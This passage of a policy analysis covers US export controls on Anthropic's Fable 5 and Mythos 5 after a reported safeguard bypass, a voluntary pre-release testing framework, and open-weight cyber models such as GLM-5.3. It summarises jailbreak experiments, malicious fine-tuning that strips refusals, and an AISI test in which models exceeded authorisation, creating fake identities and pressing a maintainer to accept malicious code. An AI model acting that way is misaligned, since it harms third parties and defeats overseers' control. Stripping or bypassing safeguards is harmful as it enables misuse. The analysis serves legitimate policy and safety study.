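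Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in later tests, eight other models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. They included Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. If these tests are right, the bypass added almost no marginal risk. But Anthropic ran them itself, and the government's letter contained no evidence to compare them with.

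Access returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted "trusted partners", US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not cover Fable 5, although that model had the stronger safeguards. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

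In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because that judgement covers the safeguards in place on 12 June, it makes the original order harder to justify.

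### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that BIS held on its 2015 draft for intrusion software. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person in every country.

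Both grounds require an export. Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula. Her request goes to a server, the model runs there, and a few lines of text come back. The government could argue that Anthropic has exported the model's weights, the text, or access to the model.

The weights are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they never leave the server. Rozenshtein points out that controlling them would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees and not its customers. It might also exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

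Treating access as an export is harder. US rules count the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is not a release, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The essay also compares access to a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules on releases inside the country exclude object code, even though a recipient can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

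BIS has also issued advisory opinions on cloud services. Mayer Brown cites three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies rely on when they treat remote use of software as outside export controls. All three are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Its supporters would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power.

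The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the Commerce Department will argue that access allows distillation, which could transfer part of the technology to a rival lab. But distillation takes a great deal of deliberate work, much like reconstructing source code, and a programmer in Toronto who uses the model is not doing that work.

The remaining possibility is that some answers are themselves controlled. Just Security has described model outputs as a security problem that restrictions on weights do not solve. The rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking product might qualify, but a corrected spreadsheet formula would not. This theory supports blocking particular answers, which Fable 5's filters were already meant to do. To justify barring all foreigners, Commerce would have to show that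 the filters were inadequate, but its letter restricted the models without mentioning particular outputs.

Under the existing rules, the critics have the stronger argument, at least for ordinary customers. No court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but the lawsuit ended after access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

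Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating over such a power in September. The executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation.

### Why published weights are harder to reach

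The directive worked within hours because one company controlled every authorised copy of the models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control when they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints. A similar directive to the developer of a published model would not disable the copies other people hold. US export rules also generally exempt published software.

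Even the one US rule written for model weights, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, did not cover published weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It would also have covered some models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use a licence exception for most destinations. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says the rule omitted open-weight models because they cannot be contained once published.

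The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation", and did not enforce it. That August, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, indicated that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). In June 2026 the administration restricted two closed models under more general powers.

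A future rule on publishing weights would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends that any licensing scheme include free-speech protections.

Governments still have some places to intervene:

- **Chips.** R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, and chips have serial numbers that officials can track. Restricting them can slow the training of new models, but people can run a published model on hardware they already own.
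- **Cloud computing.** A developer that can't buy restricted chips may be able to rent them. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 26 June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.
- **Unpublished weights.** A government can require a licence before a developer sends them abroad or gives foreign staff direct access. This is of little use against a developer outside its jurisdiction.
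- **Named companies.** Commerce can write to one company, as it did to Anthropic, or put a foreign company on the Entity List, as it did with NSO Group. Listing a company restricts its supplies but doesn't remove models it has already published.

### What the evidence had measured

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about measurement. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the finding described a model given a particular prompt for a particular task, but that the government restricted the model as though it alone had produced the result. They support this argument with two experiments on older or smaller models.

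The first tested whether a successful bypass means a model has given dangerous help. Five copies of a very small model (1.2 billion parameters) worked together to extract harmful answers from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, making 225 attempts on each. Another AI model judged the answers, and one researcher then read every answer it had counted as a success.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
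| Attempts that the AI judge counted as successful | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Attempts that produced usable harmful content, according to the researcher | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often mistaken Claude's neatly structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected every model with a bypass rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the large difference between them. The finding that Claude gave zero harmful answers is less certain than it looks, because one person read each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published scale put Claude's harmful answers at between 1.9% and 11.6%, but all three still rated GPT-4o worse.

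In the second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine vulnerabilities in a program of about 550 lines. They combined the same small model with conventional software that searched for suspicious patterns, ran prepared test inputs and detected crashes. This system found all nine, but almost all of its success came from the software around the model. Without the handmade parts, the model identified two of the vulnerable lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

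The researchers had repeatedly adjusted the system to find those nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it would work on other programs. They also did not try a larger model, which might have needed less help. AISI's tests suggest that the choice of model can matter a good deal, since Mythos Preview got further through a simulated attack than Opus 4.6 did. Riegler and colleagues have broader evidence from a separate project, AgentFlow, in which one model's success on a set of computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the surrounding software. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser.

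Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model is "necessary but not sufficient". They want whoever builds a system around a model to assess what the two can do together. EU law does not clearly give anyone this duty, because connecting software to a model uses no training compute and so doesn't make the builder a provider under the Commission's one-third test. The duty would apply to testers and companies that report or rely on capability figures. The researchers still see a use for restricting models, partly because criminals would ignore the duty and partly because outsiders may get more out of a model than the developer's own staff did in testing.

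Anthropic's comparison came close to the kind of test that Riegler and colleagues recommend. Anthropic kept the task the same and changed the model, and the weaker models produced the same demonstration. On that evidence, Amazon's report revealed little about what Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A bypass scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent result under similar conditions. The June finding should score zero if Anthropic's account of it is right. A common scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about. But the companies drafting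 this one also sell or host the models whose bypasses would be scored, so outsiders should have a say in the scoring.

### Costs and security gains

The shutdown affected far more people than the reported risk concerned. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without the model was eroding the company's ability to survive, though Legion is a litigant and the model had been available for only three days. The burden could have continued even if the government had restored access but kept the licence requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies might have to stop foreign employees and contractors from using the models, even indirectly through internal tools that send requests automatically.

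Some of the damage may outlast the order. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reports that customers, particularly in Europe, now see a risk in depending on US models for anything essential, and that more US companies are talking about open models. Because the most capable open models were Chinese, the order gave customers a reason to consider Chinese products, even though it was meant to keep a capability from foreign adversaries.

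Allies also lost access. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis. Defenders in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. The order did not cover the older, weaker Mythos Preview, so defenders who still had it could keep using it.

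In return, the government got a better filter against one technique and firmer promises of cooperation. The directive also kept foreign attackers from using Fable 5 while officials examined the report, which would have mattered if the bypass had exposed the model's full hacking ability. Officials had no process for a quick review, and waiting could have been harmful if Sacks's account was right. But Anthropic's tests and CAISI's view of the safeguards suggest that the danger was small. Anthropic could probably have trained the new filter without a worldwide shutdown, so the security gained looks modest compared with the disruption.

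Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain when similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The reversal alone does not show this, because the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. The release of GLM-5.2 is better evidence. The Chinese developer Z.ai released this open-weight model within days of the directive, and an order to Anthropic could not affect it. A security research firm told the Wall Street Journal that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos. Kahn thought this was overstated because the model seemed able to find many of the same flaws, but there was no sign that it could combine them into working attacks by itself. He expected some open model to do so within months.

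## The US framework for testing models before release

The export directive of 12 June 2026 restricted two models that Anthropic had already released. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order meant to let the government examine such models before release. Companies take part voluntarily. In August, the White House showed the detailed rules to some companies but did not publish them. The rules leave out open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after release.

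### What the order set up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to arrange the tests. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks, while CISA helps protect civilian ones. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director then decides which models qualify, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director (who advises the president on cybersecurity) and other officials.

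A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These organisations get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure, much as the members of Project Glasswing did. Officials could therefore see a model well before ordinary customers do.

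Developers can choose whether to hand over a model before release, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they can't opt out of the designation. It quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". But the designation imposes no duty under the order, and if a developer refuses to cooperate, the NSA can presumably test its model only after release.

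The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or approval for developing, publishing or distributing a model. Officials keep whatever powers other laws give them, so the provision doesn't ban licensing. The Commerce Department relied on export law for its directive ten days later.

The most useful part of the order for software vendors may be a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 30 days to form it with willing AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that participants don't duplicate each other's work. It is also meant to check that the flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute patches. Project Glasswing struggled with several of these steps, especially repairs, but the order directs officials to look for grant money only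 for detecting flaws with AI.

The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This targets the intruders, not whoever published the model or attack tool, and will do little about groups in countries that don't cooperate with US police.

### The 90-day draft

An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House planned to issue an order in May but cancelled the signing after companies complained of overregulation. Trump said at the time that he worried the order would weaken American companies' lead over their competitors, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)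 quotes Politico, which called the cut to 30 days the AI industry's "latest victory" against federal oversight.

It is less clear how much else changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, around the time of the cancelled signing. So the 90-day version may predate that draft, or the shorter access period may be the main concession the companies won. The shorter period costs a developer less in delayed sales, but it gives testers less time to build good software around a model, and that software can greatly affect what the model achieves.

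The order also decided who would lead the testing. In May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about this, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Trump gave the NSA's director the final say and left Commerce, the parent department of CAISI, with a consulting role. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd then wrote about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. If the reports were right, the public was losing a source of test results just as the government was making its new benchmark secret.

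### The rules shown to companies on 4 August

White House staff went through the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop*, citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer of a fairly strong model would have trouble telling whether the model was covered.

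During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) takes "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the rule would address the risk from companies using their strongest models internally before release, which many earlier proposals ignored. One of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was unreleased.

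Officials asked companies to submit versions of their models as close to release as possible. Testers then examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but the developer has less time to retrain it if testers find a problem.

It was unclear in late August whether the programme had started. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not say whether any company had provided an unreleased model.

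### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The executive order refers to "AI models" without distinguishing open from closed. The August framework introduced the exemption for open models, and it also states that nothing in it restricts them after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the policy. A day after the briefing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they were considering including open-weight models later.

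The framework is secret, so the reasons for the exclusion have to be inferred. One is probably that the administration wants American open models to spread. On the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer them. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* also reports his view that traditional regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. Nvidia, a leading US developer of open-weight models, also had a chance to make its case when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before, though Mitchell does not report that Huang asked for an exemption.

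Another likely reason is that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A voluntary programme depends on developers wanting the US government's goodwill, and Chinese companies have little reason to give it their unreleased models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*). CAISI can still test Chinese models once they are public.

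This doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers, who could cooperate as easily as OpenAI. Open-weight models were also less capable than the best closed ones in August, but they were only a few months behind on cyber tasks, according to AISI. Testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for the models the framework covers, because nobody can recall published weights, while faults in a closed model are easier to correct after release.

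It is also unclear whom the exclusion helps. Nolan reports that it may spare companies trying to catch up with the leaders some regulatory trouble. But some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval, and they don't know whether they could submit their own models for testing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that the policy could help Chinese open-source companies, which is "probably not what they want". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears domination by a few closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition.

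### Secrecy and the dispute up to late 2026

Critics on the left and right objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This distinction seems right, because publishing the test questions could help developers train for them and might teach attackers something. Publishing the review terms or the criteria for choosing partners would do neither.

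Smaller companies also have a competitive complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly absent from the August preview, so their larger rivals knew rules that they did not. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee advanced models and has co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act to that end. Anthropic has called for mandatory testing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally opposes regulation, sees the framework as effectively a licensing system.

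The legal group Protect Democracy sued four federal offices on 1 September for records of the framework. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The order doesn't go that far, since it lets a developer decline a review and publish anyway. But a company that saw Anthropic lose two products overnight in June might not feel free to decline. The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, but the administration later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

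The White House announced more voluntary measures on 29 September. Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A separate order that day made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

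The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, which has tested several American models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, because its director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting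 political pressure. The paper also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners.

### How to test a model that users can alter

Users can alter an open-weight model, so its developer needs to know how much harm a capable attacker could do with an altered version. OpenAI tried to measure this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

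1. **Remove the safeguards.** The researchers gave the model further training that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, until it almost never refused. Without this step, a low score might only mean that the model had declined to try.
2. **Train it for attack.** They then trained the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A separate effort trained it on biology tasks relevant to creating a threat.
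3. **Supply good tools.** The model could write and run code in the hacking exercises and browse the web in the biology tasks. A tester today would also connect it to the best attack software available and allow many attempts.
4. **Compare it with existing models.** OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with open-weight models from other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot.
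5. **Set a threshold for release.** OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of capability, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level in both biology and cybersecurity.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier by much. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that the best models came within five points of human experts' estimated score.

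This was a much harder test than checking whether the unaltered model refuses dangerous requests, and an ordinary criminal could not easily have matched OpenAI's training. But capture-the-flag exercises are usually smaller and tidier than real networks, so training on them may not bring out every ability that matters in an intrusion. OpenAI also ran the tests, set the threshold and made the decision itself. The results predate models like Mythos Preview and do not show how risky it would be to release a stronger model now.

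The threshold step is the hardest to carry over from closed models, because an open-weight developer can add few lasting safeguards when a model crosses a danger level. The developer may have to delay the release or keep the weights private. Zhang points out that the US and UK governments have recognised restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to restrict them.

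If the White House extends its framework to open-weight models, reviewers will need the weights and enough hardware to train them further. Chat access to the finished model would let them measure only what it does with its safeguards in place.

### Which attackers to assume

The main testing methods are automated tests, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from a model, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. The results depend on which attackers the testers are imitating. An uplift trial with students is weak evidence of what a criminal gang could achieve, and an expert who succeeds may be relying on skills that most attackers lack.

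Zhang proposes that testers describe the attacker before they start, using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For a cyber test, the attacker might be a lone beginner with a laptop and a free weekend, or a group with several programmers, rented servers and six months to prepare. Two laboratories that report different results for the same model could then check whether they had assumed different attackers.

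Writing the profile down first also prevents a developer from choosing a weak attacker after seeing an alarming result. Zhang compares this to medical trials, in which researchers commit to an analysis plan before they see the data. The proposal comes from a master's project based on published research. It will make results more comparable only if developers and evaluators adopt it.

When a model's weights are open, a beginner can download any altered version that a well-equipped group publishes. A developer that worries mainly about unskilled attackers therefore still needs to test what skilled ones could make and share.

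### What no test can settle

A successful attack in a test proves that the model can carry out that attack under those conditions, but a failure is much harder to interpret because better training, tools or instructions might have produced a success. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that month that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

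Testing is itself risky, especially when testers turn off safeguards to find out what a model can do. In August AISI disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had given them internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, according to Nextgov/FCW, a model created fake identities and pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. An open-weight model trained specifically for attack would need at least as much containment as these models.

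Even a perfect test would measure a model's capabilities only on the day it was run. The published weights remain available while attack software and knowledge of how to train models for hacking improve. A developer therefore has to estimate how much stronger an attacker could make the model over several years. Testing also cannot determine how much added risk is acceptable in return for the benefits of an open release.

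## GLM-5.3: an open release after a two-week delay

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that came close to Claude Mythos Preview at writing exploits, ten days after the White House showed companies a testing framework that left out open-weight models. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, then published them on 28 August 2026. Anyone with enough computing power to run the model could then use a capability that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

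### How AISI measured the lag

Defenders' time to prepare depends on how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's capabilities. In July, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, based on two kinds of test.

The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak form of encryption. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need. The lowest level had 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest had 8 for experts with more than ten years' practice. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

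The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models at hacking even when it was new, so V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than seven months. AISI's range therefore describes only the best open-weight model. In unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

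The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, although V4-Pro would not get as far in each. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed.

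AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results, because it has only a few simulated networks. When a model gets stuck partway through one, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. AISI did not assume that open-weight models would soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

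### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses other tests and rates the model's cyber skill as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which again gives a lag of four months. CAISI puts the results of several tests on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. A lead of 400 points on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91% of the time.

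One of the tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI checks how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running an attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of them, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had turned off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less out of those models than the scores suggest.

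GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state one.

In July, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 stronger than GLM-5.2 but well below the best US models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
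|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench flaws for which the model built a complete exploit, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

In one of its ten attempts, Kimi K3 did much better than its average and finished "The Last Ones", about three and a half months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

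### The announcement and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". In *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model on the hosting platform Hugging Face, the company writes that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from further training. It adds that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

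According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai trained the model on a wide variety of tasks in simulated workspaces and rewarded it when another AI model judged that it had succeeded. The company deliberately included tasks that rewarded finding security flaws, but it had not aimed for such a large improvement in building exploits. "Emergent" therefore describes the model's skill at building exploits better than its skill at finding flaws.

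Any delay could have only a limited effect because the base model's weights had been public since June. Another group with enough money and suitable practice tasks could have tried similar training without waiting for Z.ai.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Only selected security partners would get access during that time, in controlled environments. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) also describes a limited release to trusted partners. However, DeepLearning.AI lists paid subscriptions and a public API among the ways to use the model, so it is unclear how far Z.ai restricted its own service, where it could still monitor and ban customers.

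A researcher at Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as seeing "more sophisticated" risk management in China. Two months later, the Chinese government proposed export controls on AI attack technology.

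Z.ai gave only a general description of the protections it added. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Z.ai said it designed the protections to allow legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching security and authorised testing. Only the refusal training is part of the weights, so the other two protect only Z.ai's own service.

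*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, lists some of the outsiders who tested the model with the company, including Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin and Venustech, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. It is unclear what these testers concluded about the safeguards, or whether Z.ai changed the weights in response to their findings.

Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders and a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access. It argued that maintainers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," it wrote on X. Hugging Face's investigation in July of the break-in by OpenAI's models gave this argument some support. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 because safeguards kept leading US models from helping. Z.ai's prices also suit small teams. It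 charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic had charged Glasswing participants $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview.

Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once its weights were public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models of this strength would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the two companies' statements are compatible, since the same model can help both defenders and intruders.

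### Z.ai's ledger of flaws

On the day of the announcement, Z.ai also opened a public website listing flaws that its GLM models had found. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 projects, including operating systems, browser engines and network protocols. Axios names the Linux kernel and products from VMware and Apache among the affected software.

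Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media describes 1,097 as medium to high severity, but Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. If SC Media is right, fewer than 45% of the flaws were serious, because its count includes medium-severity ones. Comparing Z.ai's ratings with the maintainers' own, as Garrity did with Anthropic's ratings, could settle this.

The total also depends on how carefully people checked the findings. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), AI models caused 759 crashes in the paper that introduced CyberGym, the test of reproducing known flaws. Manual checking confirmed nine new vulnerabilities among them. Z.ai's total is supposed to cover only verified flaws, so it should include few unconfirmed crashes.

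A ledger lets outsiders check a company's claims and gives software vendors some public credit for their repairs. But Z.ai's two-week delay left little time for patching. Maintainers had taken two weeks on average to patch the serious Mythos Preview findings that they did fix. After 28 August, anyone could use GLM-5.3 to look for the flaws it had found for Z.ai, including those that vendors had not yet fixed.

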